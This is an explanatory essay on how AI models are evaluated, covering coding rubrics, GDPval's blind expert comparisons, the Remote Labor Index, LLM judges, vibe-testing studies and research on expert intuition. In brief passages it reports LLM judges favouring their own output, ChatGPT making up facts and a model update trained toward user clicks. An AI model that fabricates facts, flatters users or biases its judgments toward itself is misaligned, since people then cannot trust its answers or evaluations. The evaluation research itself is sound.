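The lower scores on version 2.0 can't show how much of the models' earlier success came from fitting version 1.1, because Cognition deliberately made the new tasks harder. Models that had merely learned to satisfy version 1.1 should lose some of their advantage on new tasks, but testing this requires similar difficulty, which Recht and colleagues tried to maintain when they collected new ImageNet photographs. The order of the eight models stayed fairly similar (a rank correlation of 0.83). SWE-2's score may have fallen because it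 had fitted the older rubrics especially well, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost about as many points, so SWE-2 may simply struggle with larger tasks.

There is little outside evidence on FrontierCode. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode 1.1 but takes the scores from Cognition's leaderboard, and rates the benchmark "Not enough info". It also notes that models run in different software, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a score partly reflects that software.

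The closest thing to an independent comparison is *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark with tasks written by experts, rubrics, and rules against rewarding changes that a reviewer would reject. Opus 5.5 and Astra lead there too, in a statistical tie, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes sixth of seven. On DeepSWE, the three models score within a point of one another, and DeepSeek is third. Two groups of experts have therefore found a large difference between models that score almost equally on DeepSWE.

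*ExpertCrowd-SWE* also shows that an average can hide large differences on individual tasks. Opus 5.5 and Astra often did well on different tasks. Their per-task scores had a correlation of only 0.42 and differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. A programmer who says one of them is much better may be right about their own kind of work.

Agreement between two rubric-based benchmarks can't show that maintainers prefer the higher-scoring code, because both benchmarks could miss the same things. One test would be to give maintainers who didn't write the rubrics a mix of high- and low-scoring patches, without the scores, and ask which they would merge. Another would be to grade the patches that the projects originally merged against the rubrics. METR did something similar when it used human patches as its baseline, but Lu and colleagues report neither test.

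The human patches that projects merged might not score very well on these rubrics. The reference solution differs from the merged change in 60% of the tasks in version 1.0 and 80% of those in version 2.0, often because reviewers had found a subtle fault in the merged change. One audit by a software agent found a security hole in a project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. The rubrics describe what maintainers would require after thinking about a task for 40 hours, which is more than they require in ordinary review.

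*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) shows how lenient ordinary review can be. It examined agents' attempts to speed up slow code, including 30 that maintainers had merged. Nine of the 30 made no significant difference to the main workload or slowed it down, and nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that their tests never reached. The tests that came with a fix usually passed on the old code too. A fix for speed shouldn't change a program's results, so only a test that measures speed would fail on the old code. But only about one fix in nine, merged or not, had such a test, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of cases. A benchmark that perfectly predicted these maintainers' decisions would have approved fixes that didn't work.

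FrontierCode may therefore be more useful as a test of what careful maintainers think code should be like than as a forecast of what they will merge. Whether they are right is a separate question. Xia and Miller argue that the decisive measure of a coding agent is how much its work burdens the project over time. The objection to Version 2 of the warning patch likewise rests on a prediction that someone will one day change LOG_WARNING(), and the patch will do no harm if nobody does. Data from real projects can't yet be matched to FrontierCode's scores, because studies usually identify the agent but not the model it runs. Kraishan, for instance, found that Claude Code's merged pull requests needed far less follow-up than people's, relative to their size, while Devin's needed about as much, but each of these agents has run many models.

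## GDPval: professionals comparing work blind

In GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals compare a model's work with a human's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better overall. Because they judge finished work, they can also react to a fault or merit that no rubric anticipated, whereas FrontierCode's maintainers have to decide what matters in a patch before they see it.

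### Whose work the tasks represent

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. GPT-4o labeled each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency, were digital. This produced 44 occupations, from software developers to audio and video technicians, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. GDPval therefore leaves out manual work, which makes up much of the economy.

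The task writers averaged 14 years' experience in their occupations. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced, such as a document or spreadsheet. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220 of them, five for each occupation. Half of these 220 took a professional five hours or more.

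### A stage plot, from brief to verdict

One task is for a technician who works for a touring band. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes the full brief. Before the band arrives, each venue needs a stage plot, a one-page plan showing where the microphones, amplifiers and monitors (loudspeakers that let musicians hear themselves) will go. The two main singers use earpieces but also want monitors in front of them. The bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. The technician has to draw all this with icons, put the front of the stage at the bottom of the page, and add numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

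The brief places the bass player at stage right, which is on the right for a musician facing the audience but on the left of this page. If a model drew the bass player on the right, the plan could look good and still lead the crew to set up the stage the wrong way round. Another technician would probably notice the mistake, but a visitor to Chatbot Arena might vote for the nicer drawing.

The grader, who works in the same occupation, reads the brief, ranks the unlabeled plans and explains the ranking in writing. If one plan has ugly icons and the other looks good but is mirrored, the grader decides on the spot which fault is worse. A rubric would show which criteria a plan failed, but here readers have to look for its faults in the grader's explanation.

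OpenAI ran each model three times on each task, and three graders compared each attempt with the human's work, for a total of nine comparisons per task. If a model's stage plots win four comparisons, tie two and lose three, its win rate on that task is 44%, and its rate of wins and ties is 67%. GDPval's public leaderboard reports both kinds of rate, according to Epoch AI.

If a model and a professional were equally good and some comparisons were ties, the model's rate of wins and ties would be above 50%, because ties count toward it. If they tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40%, and the model's rate would be 60%.

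The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files, but its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### How often graders agree, and how small a difference they can detect

Patwardhan and colleagues record a verdict *H* as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

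1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|.

Human graders agreed with one another 70.8% of the time by this measure. OpenAI's automated grader, built from GPT-5, agreed with the humans 65.7% of the time.

The five-point gap understates the difference between the human and automated graders because both figures include a lot of agreement by chance. Two graders who flipped coins and never called a tie would agree half the time. The humans were 20.8 points above that level and the automated grader 15.7, or about three-quarters as far. Chance agreement is also higher when one side nearly always wins. If graders prefer the human's work 88% of the time, two of them will agree on 79% of deliverables even if each chooses the other 12% at random. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models.

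A single verdict is therefore unreliable, but averaging many of them removes most of the noise. One can estimate how much remains from the 70.8%, ignoring ties. If two graders disagree on 29.2% of deliverables, disagreement between graders contributes half of that, or 0.146, to the variance of a verdict. A model that wins 40% of the time has a total variance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so 0.094 comes from real differences between deliverables. If these arise because some tasks suit the model better than others, the standard error over 220 tasks and 1,980 verdicts is

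√(0.094/220 + 0.146/1,980) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such models would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of less than 6 points could be chance. The threshold is somewhat lower if both models find the same tasks hard. Adding graders would barely help, because most of the error comes from the limited number of tasks. But with only one verdict per task, the gap would have to be about 9 points. As with Chatbot Arena's votes, more verdicts wouldn't correct a shared bias, such as a weakness for attractive slides.

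### First results from human graders

OpenAI tested seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own benchmark therefore put a competitor first, which is somewhat reassuring. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. Claude did especially well on appearance, including slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. An accountant might reasonably prefer GPT-5 despite Claude's higher overall score.

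A win rate also counts a wrong medical diagnosis and a slightly dull memo equally as losses. To find out how serious GPT-5's losses were, OpenAI showed a sample of them to other experts. They rated about 3% as catastrophic, another 26% as unfit for use, and roughly half as acceptable but worse than the human's work. In the other 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and thought the model's work was better.

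### Whole freelance projects

A month after GDPval, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the *Remote Labor Index*, on which the same generation of models performed far worse. Scale AI describes freelance projects as complete, self-contained jobs with a clear brief and a price. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include product animations, floor plans, browser games and sound effects.

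Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI's work succeeds if they judge that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still look unprofessional. They switched to an overall verdict, decided by a majority of three evaluators.

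The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many failures were obvious. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and some houses changed shape from one view to the next. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupt files or similar technical faults, and 36% were incomplete.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost everything failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. When the evaluators compared two AI deliverables, and could also call them equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

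| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, design, audio |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Do graders know which work is human? | Not officially | Yes |
| Average time per comparison | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5's first result | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The latest scores, from July 2026, are much higher. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, all from human evaluators. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) first gave the top score as 16.1%.) Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. The scores cover 240 projects, so Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 20%, and Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is only about five projects.

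Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. The new ones could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticized each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

### Why GPT-5 did so much better on GDPval

A stricter pass mark doesn't explain the difference. Both benchmarks require the model to match or beat a professional. Requiring only that the work be acceptable to a client would have raised GPT-5's score on GDPval, since about half of its losing work was acceptable.

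The kind of work matters much more. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval found models near human level at tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Their own benchmark includes little of this work. They left out content writing and related categories partly because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would provide little information. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to track future progress, but it lowers the first scores. If writing had made up a tenth of the projects and Manus had succeeded at half of the writing projects, its score would have been about 7% (0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%) instead of 2.5%.

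Models' win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, which suggests project length as another possible explanation, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index in 2026. Models could do hours of human work in minutes on some coding and digital art projects, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index also knew which work came from an AI, and their training covered common AI faults, so they may have been too harsh. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons and found none in which an evaluator had wrongly preferred the human's work. With a sample this small, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice Manus's score. Correcting for errors at that rate would raise the score only to about 8%.

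The two results are therefore compatible. In 2025, a manager could have found GPT-5 useful for drafting reports, while someone who tried to animate a product with it would have got nothing usable.

### Full briefs, single attempts and polish

GDPval's graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, so most of the tasks leave out a difficult part of many jobs, working out what is needed. A client may not know what they want, and an employee often has to work out which file contains the right numbers. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tested its effect by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to find the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The researchers plan to make later versions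 more interactive.

As in FrontierCode, a model also gets no feedback on its attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues reply in part by estimating how much time a professional would save by trying the model once and redoing the work if it wasn't good enough. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review the result, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the professional needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, *M* is about 4.5 minutes, *R* is 109 and *H* is 404, so *T* is about 360 minutes. The professional works only 1.12 times as fast as without AI, although GPT-5 alone is 90 times as fast as a person. With GPT-4o, they would be slower than without it. The estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which could easily outweigh a saving of 44 minutes.

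Graders also reward polish. OpenAI wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and check them for errors before submitting. This eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 points. The gain is small enough to be partly chance, and the prompt also asked the model to check its work against the instructions, which may have helped. But the result suggests that some of the models' losses had little to do with their grasp of the subject.

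Patwardhan and colleagues regard judgments of style and appearance as an advantage, because professionals care about them too. This is reasonable, since a venue's crew has to be able to read a stage plot to use it. But graders notice polish quickly, while a wrong number can take an hour to find. A hurried grader will therefore probably give polish too much weight, and a developer who wants a higher score may improve the formatting first.

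### LLM judges in place of professionals

At 109 minutes per comparison, 1,980 verdicts on one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000 at median wages. The real figures are probably lower, because graders can rank several deliverables together and may work faster when they see a task again. Grading this way is still too expensive to repeat for every new release.

OpenAI offered its automated grader to the public, but warned that it could not fully replace experts. The grader can't use the internet and has trouble with sounds other than speech, and OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. It also agreed less with human graders when judging OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because language models tend to favor their own output.

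The most recent GDPval rankings, from November 2026, come from GDPval-AA, in which Artificial Analysis runs each model once on the 220 public tasks and a panel of LLM judges compares the results in pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, each plus or minus about 26. If the points work as they do in Chatbot Arena, a 10-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons, so their order means very little. Reasoning effort can affect the score more than the choice of model does. Fable 5.2 scored 1830 at its highest setting and 1753 at the next one down.

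These scores can't be compared with Opus 4.1's 47.6%. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes an earlier version that anchored the scale to professionals' work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 2.1 instead fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Opus 5.5's score of 1866 means that judges would prefer its work to that model's about 82% of the time, but doesn't show whether they would prefer it to a professional's.

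The Center for AI Safety's experience suggests that such judges are more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how much of their work humans would accept. It built an LLM judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of four older models' work as human evaluators had, roughly 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans accepted 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.90).

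In one project, the client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around, which today's models do poorly. A panel of LLM judges wouldn't help much if they all had the same weakness.

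## Vibe-testing: users' own trials turned into a method

GDPval's graders assess work from their own occupation, but someone else chose the tasks. People choosing a model can instead vibe-test the candidates on their own tasks, much as OpenAI's staff do in their vibe checks. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this and built an automated version.

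### How people test models themselves

The researchers first surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through platforms such as X and Reddit. Nearly all had a technical background, 92% used AI tools daily, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Of those who answered the question, 86% had found that a model felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested.

That 86% appears to be 38 of 44 people, so the share among all 51 volunteers could be as low as 75%. The bigger problem is that people who enjoy experimenting with models are more likely to answer a survey about it. Respondents could also answer yes if just one model had surprised them in years of daily use. When asked how closely their impressions matched published results, half of those who answered chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and nobody chose 1. Many seem to regard benchmarks as a fair guide that is sometimes wrong.

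Among respondents, 73% tried tasks from their own work, 65% compared models' answers side by side, and 45% gave vague instructions to see how a model would handle them. About half improvised their tests, and only one in ten had a consistent set. Someone who tries different prompts on each new model can easily mistake easier prompts for a better model.

The most common complaint about benchmarks was that they fail to measure how well a model fits a person's workflow (61%), followed by its style and tone (41%). Itzhak and colleagues point out that people test for these qualities themselves. But the survey's introduction had listed workflow, clarity, tone and the handling of ambiguity as things a vibe-tester might notice, which may have suggested the answers.

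The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models, half from YouTube and the rest from Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests, and then checked the results. They selected the comparisons for variety, so the collection shows what people test but not how often.

### Adapting the question and the criteria

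Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing as evaluation through interaction in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. A benchmark fixes both for everyone. From the survey and the public comparisons, the researchers derived seven input dimensions, which describe the request, and eleven output dimensions, which describe how a person judges the answer. These are some of them:

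| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Input: task type | Debugging code instead of writing it |
| Input: real-world context | A bug in the user's own project |
| Input: framing | An explanation for a beginner |
| Input: underspecification | A request that leaves out details on purpose |
| Input: constraints | An answer in a fixed data format |
| Output: clarity | The explanation is easy to follow |
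| Output: cognitive load | The answer introduces too many ideas at once |
| Output: workflow fit | The code can go straight into a project |
| Output: friction | The model keeps ignoring an instruction |
| Output: reliability | The same prompt works again the next day |

One reviewer asked two models to explain a technical idea to a lay reader by comparing it to cooking, and praised one answer as clear and intuitive. Another reader might have wanted more detail and preferred the other model, even if both explanations were accurate. Construct validity therefore depends partly on the user, because a test of clarity that works well for a beginner may not work for an expert.

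### An automated vibe-test

The automated version works on short coding problems and has three steps.

1. An LLM turns a brief description of a user into a profile of what they ask for and what they value in an answer. Each output dimension has a weight from 1 to 5.
2. An LLM rewrites each benchmark problem as that user might ask it. A further check compares the two versions to make sure that the same solution would still be correct.
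3. Two models answer, and software runs the benchmark's tests on their code. If only one model passes, it wins. Otherwise LLM judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on seven dimensions, seeing each pair in both orders, and the weights decide the winner.

The researchers wrote four user profiles: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Suppose the judges find model A clearer, more humanlike and better suited to the user's role, while model B is better on the other four dimensions. A wins by 14 points to 8 with the beginner's weights, but B wins by 11 to 8 with the advanced developer's.

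One of the original problems asks in a single sentence for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. GPT-5.1's version for the beginner is about ten times as long and describes a student of introductory statistics who wants readable code, an explanation before each block, a recap and small experiments to try. The version for the advanced developer asks only for the code and a brief note on how it works and how efficient it is.

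### How the preferred model changed

Itzhak and colleagues compared four pairs of models on 100 problems from MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. One pair was GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model also made by OpenAI. As a control, they reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. GPT-5.1 won the following shares of comparisons:

| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
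|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Personalized | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

Both models passed the tests on about 94% of the original problems, so the tests barely distinguished between them. Yet the judges almost always preferred GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner and GPT-5.1 for the advanced developer. Both users had asked the same questions, so the difference came from their criteria. GPT-OSS-20B explained its code at length, like a tutor, while GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions.

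Personalizing the prompts raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner from 3% to 77%. Neutral rewording had almost no effect, so rewording alone can't explain the rise. Length can't explain it either, because adding only one to three suitable words, such as "simple", raised the rate to 16%.

But a personalized prompt also describes what the judges will look for. GPT-5.1 apparently gives a beginner much better explanations when prompted for them, so part of the rise comes from how well it follows instructions. A beginner who asks questions without such instructions might still prefer GPT-OSS-20B.

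The four users also disagreed less once their prompts described what they wanted. GPT-5.1's win rate ranged from 1% to 91% across users on the original prompts and from 43% to 77% on the personalized ones. Across the 16 combinations of user and model pair, the newer or larger model won most comparisons in 8 with the original prompts and in 15 with the personalized ones, though sometimes only narrowly. I find this more interesting than the reversal for the beginner, because it suggests that some apparent differences in taste disappear when people say what they want.

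### Simulated users and human judges

No beginner took part in these comparisons. The two models being compared, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, were also two of the three judges, and GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts. When only the third judge's verdicts are counted, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner still rises from 7% to 72%, so the judges' preference for their own answers probably isn't the main reason for the increase.

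The result depends more on which model rewrites the prompts. When Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rewrote them and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge, GPT-5.1's win rate rose only from 4% to 40%, so GPT-OSS-20B remained the beginner's preferred model. The change of judges, which Itzhak and colleagues suggest was responsible, can explain only part of the drop from the original 77%. If the three judges' votes count equally, removing GPT-5.1's votes would lower that figure to no less than about 65%, even if GPT-5.1 had voted for itself every time. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the new prompts.

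Some of Qwen's prompts added strange requirements. For the advanced developer, Qwen rewrote the problem about binary digits as a request for embedded software with a one-megabyte memory limit, which few people would demand of such a small Python function.

The researchers also based two profiles on real people's public material and tested each on 25 problems. GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 4% to 68% for a beginner who posts on a Reddit forum about Python, and from 28% to 53% for the YouTube programming channel Fireship. It had started at 91% for the invented advanced developer, so two users with the same label can want very different things. GPT-5.1 apparently scored lower for Fireship because that profile also included a preference for explanations simple enough for the channel's viewers. Even for these real people, the researchers had LLMs guess the preferences instead of asking the people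 themselves.

As a check, six graduate students compared pairs of answers from the point of view of the beginner or the advanced developer. On original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the LLM judges 89% of the time. On personalized prompts, these figures fell to 40% and 50%. Choosing at random among the two answers and a tie would produce 33% agreement.

Only 8 of the 32 comparisons used personalized prompts, and several students admitted to skimming the longer answers, so Itzhak and colleagues call the results for those prompts inconclusive. The high agreement on original prompts is also inflated, because the researchers excluded very long answers and cases where the LLM judges disagreed. The students never compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, so no human judgments directly support the 77% figure. Researchers could test this by asking actual beginners to write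 their own prompts and choose between unlabeled answers.

### VibeCheck and Vibe Checker

Two earlier methods also try to measure what users notice, but neither starts from an individual user. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) asked why Meta's Llama-3-70B did about as well in Chatbot Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which beat it on benchmarks such as MMLU. They define a vibe as an axis, such as formal to friendly, along which people can see that two texts differ.

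Their program shows GPT-4o small batches of paired answers and asks it to list such axes. Two cheaper LLM judges then score each pair on each axis, giving 1 if model A ranks higher, −1 if model B does and 0 if there is no clear difference. Judges should agree on a useful vibe, and it should separate the two models and help predict which answer people prefer. The average score measures separation. If A is friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs, B is friendlier in 20 and the rest are equal, the average is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. The program drops axes with too little agreement or separation, then looks for new ones in the pairs where it still mistakes one model for the other.

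Llama was funnier than its rivals, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. Arena voters tended to like all of these traits. Using ten such traits, the program could tell which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but it predicted voters' choices only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4o wrote a list of ten common traits without seeing the answers, and that list predicted voters' choices about as well. A trait that predicts preference may not cause it, since an answer can seem more engaging because it is more accurate.

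Dunlap and colleagues also compared the program's findings with ten differences that human readers had noticed between ChatGPT's answers and people's. The program found most of them but missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts, which matters more to most users than its tone.

*Vibe Checker*, since renamed *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models follow instructions about how to write code. It has 30 instructions, based mostly on the rules of a popular Python style checker. One limits line length, and another limits the number of branches in a function. A program can check whether the code follows each instruction, without an LLM judge.

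Zhong and colleagues added five of these instructions to each problem in two existing coding benchmarks and tested 31 models. When models received all five at once, the best result came from Claude 4 Opus, which followed all of them on 46.75% of everyday programming tasks. The instructions also made models somewhat more likely to fail the original tests, although they didn't change what the code was supposed to do.

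The researchers then checked whether these scores matched people's preferences, using Chatbot Arena's ratings for coding. They combined the two scores as

α × (instruction following) + (1 − α) × (tests passed),

where α is a weight from 0 to 1. On everyday tasks, the combined score's correlation with the ratings was highest at an α of 0.4, or 0.7 if only the order of the models counted. On contest problems, passing the tests was a better guide than following instructions.

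Zhong and colleagues report that the combination clearly beat either score alone. However, they chose α to give the highest correlation, and because 0 and 1 were among the options, the best combination could never do worse than either score. The result would be more convincing if an α chosen on some models also predicted the ratings of other models.

These checks are easy to run and repeat, but they cover only part of a programmer's judgment. No style tool can measure whether an explanation suits a beginner. The checks also test explicit instructions, whereas a user may find code hard to read without having asked for short lines. If developers use the checks as a reward in training, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, Goodhart's law may apply here too.

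### When personal results don't add up to one ranking

The results of different users' personal tests may not combine into a single ranking. Suppose one user ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ranking can agree with the majority on every pair, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. The Bradley-Terry method would give all three models the same score, although every user has a clear favorite.

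It is hard to tell how much real users differ, because the estimate depends on the ranking method. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method, but 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it slightly after each vote.

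Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users, but much of the disagreement could be noise. Each user submitted 59 different prompts on average, and there were 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so personal rankings would differ widely even if all 115 users had identical tastes. The large gap between the two methods, which used the same votes, also suggests that there were too few votes per user. Checking whether a user's personal ranking predicts their later votes better than the overall ranking does would test this.

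Rankings for groups of users are less noisy than rankings for individuals because each group has more votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that rankings based on voters' language predicted those voters' choices better than the global ranking, while rankings based on the type of task were little better than the global one. Grok-4, for example, was among the top five overall but fell to 52nd among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A company choosing a model for customers in Cairo would probably do better with a ranking for their language than with the global one, even if it knew nothing about their individual tastes.

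Users can also build a ranking from shared data. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interface in which people choose kinds of prompts, give each a weight and see how the ranking changes. Suppose model A scores 70 on coding and 50 on writing, while model B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, B leads by 62.5 to 60. With 80% of the weight on coding, A leads by 66 to 61. Two people who disagree about the models can see whether the disagreement comes from their different weights.

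This adapts the choice of tasks but not the criteria for judging the answers. A beginner who gives all the weight to coding would still get a ranking based on other voters' preferences in code, and those voters may have wanted the short answers that dissatisfied the simulated beginner.

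## When judgment comes before measurement, and when it misleads

People who vibe-test a model form impressions that can be right or wrong. OpenAI's testers felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off, and they had sensed a real fault. METR's developers thought AI was saving them time, but they were wrong. Psychologists have spent decades studying when to trust such impressions. The history of the thermometer shows how people can build a good measure when they have only their impressions to check it against, which the psychologists' work mostly leaves out.

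### Practice and feedback

Daniel Kahneman showed how often intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. They looked for the differences between their views and found that they agreed on most points. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that skilled intuition develops only when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the judge can learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

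In this account, intuition is a form of recognition. A commander who has seen hundreds of fires recognizes the pattern of a new one and thinks of a single plausible action. He imagines carrying it out, and changes or drops it only if he foresees a problem. He may be unable to say which cues he used.

In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, neonatal nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and worked out a list of signs, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at a second hospital and built a training program from it.

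These nurses noticed something before the available test could detect it, as practitioners sometimes do with AI models. But the nurses also found out fairly soon whether the infant was ill, while someone who admires a model's prose may never find out whether their judgment was right.

Long experience does not help where valid cues are missing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term political forecasts and found after 15 years that they were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. An earlier review by James Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, but poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and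 think it is typical.

METR's developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take a long time, because they had finished many similar tasks and seen how long each took. They had no comparable practice at judging how much time AI saved.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to check. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a milder form of this problem, since it counted the same kind of clicks that the company had just trained the model to get.

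A judge's confidence is a poor guide to which situation they are in. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak and repetitive. A reader who saw 20 posts praising GPT-4.5's "magic" might have felt sure of it, although many of the writers had probably seen Altman describe it the same way. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions, so it makes sense to examine those conditions.

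### Experts against formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares two ways of combining data. In the clinical method, somebody thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Both methods can use the same data, including human judgments such as an interviewer's ratings, so a formula that replaces an expert's final judgment can still depend on the expert's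 observations.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behavior, is the largest test of Meehl's claim in this literature. It found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Experts therefore matched or beat the formula in more than half of the studies, though a formula that only ties may still be the better choice because it is cheaper.

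Kahneman and Klein deny that these results show that experts are inept. Most of the tasks involved weak and noisy cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. None of the studies found clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula had used. Formulas also do better than people when the right answer is highly predictable, but only because people's attention sometimes lapses.

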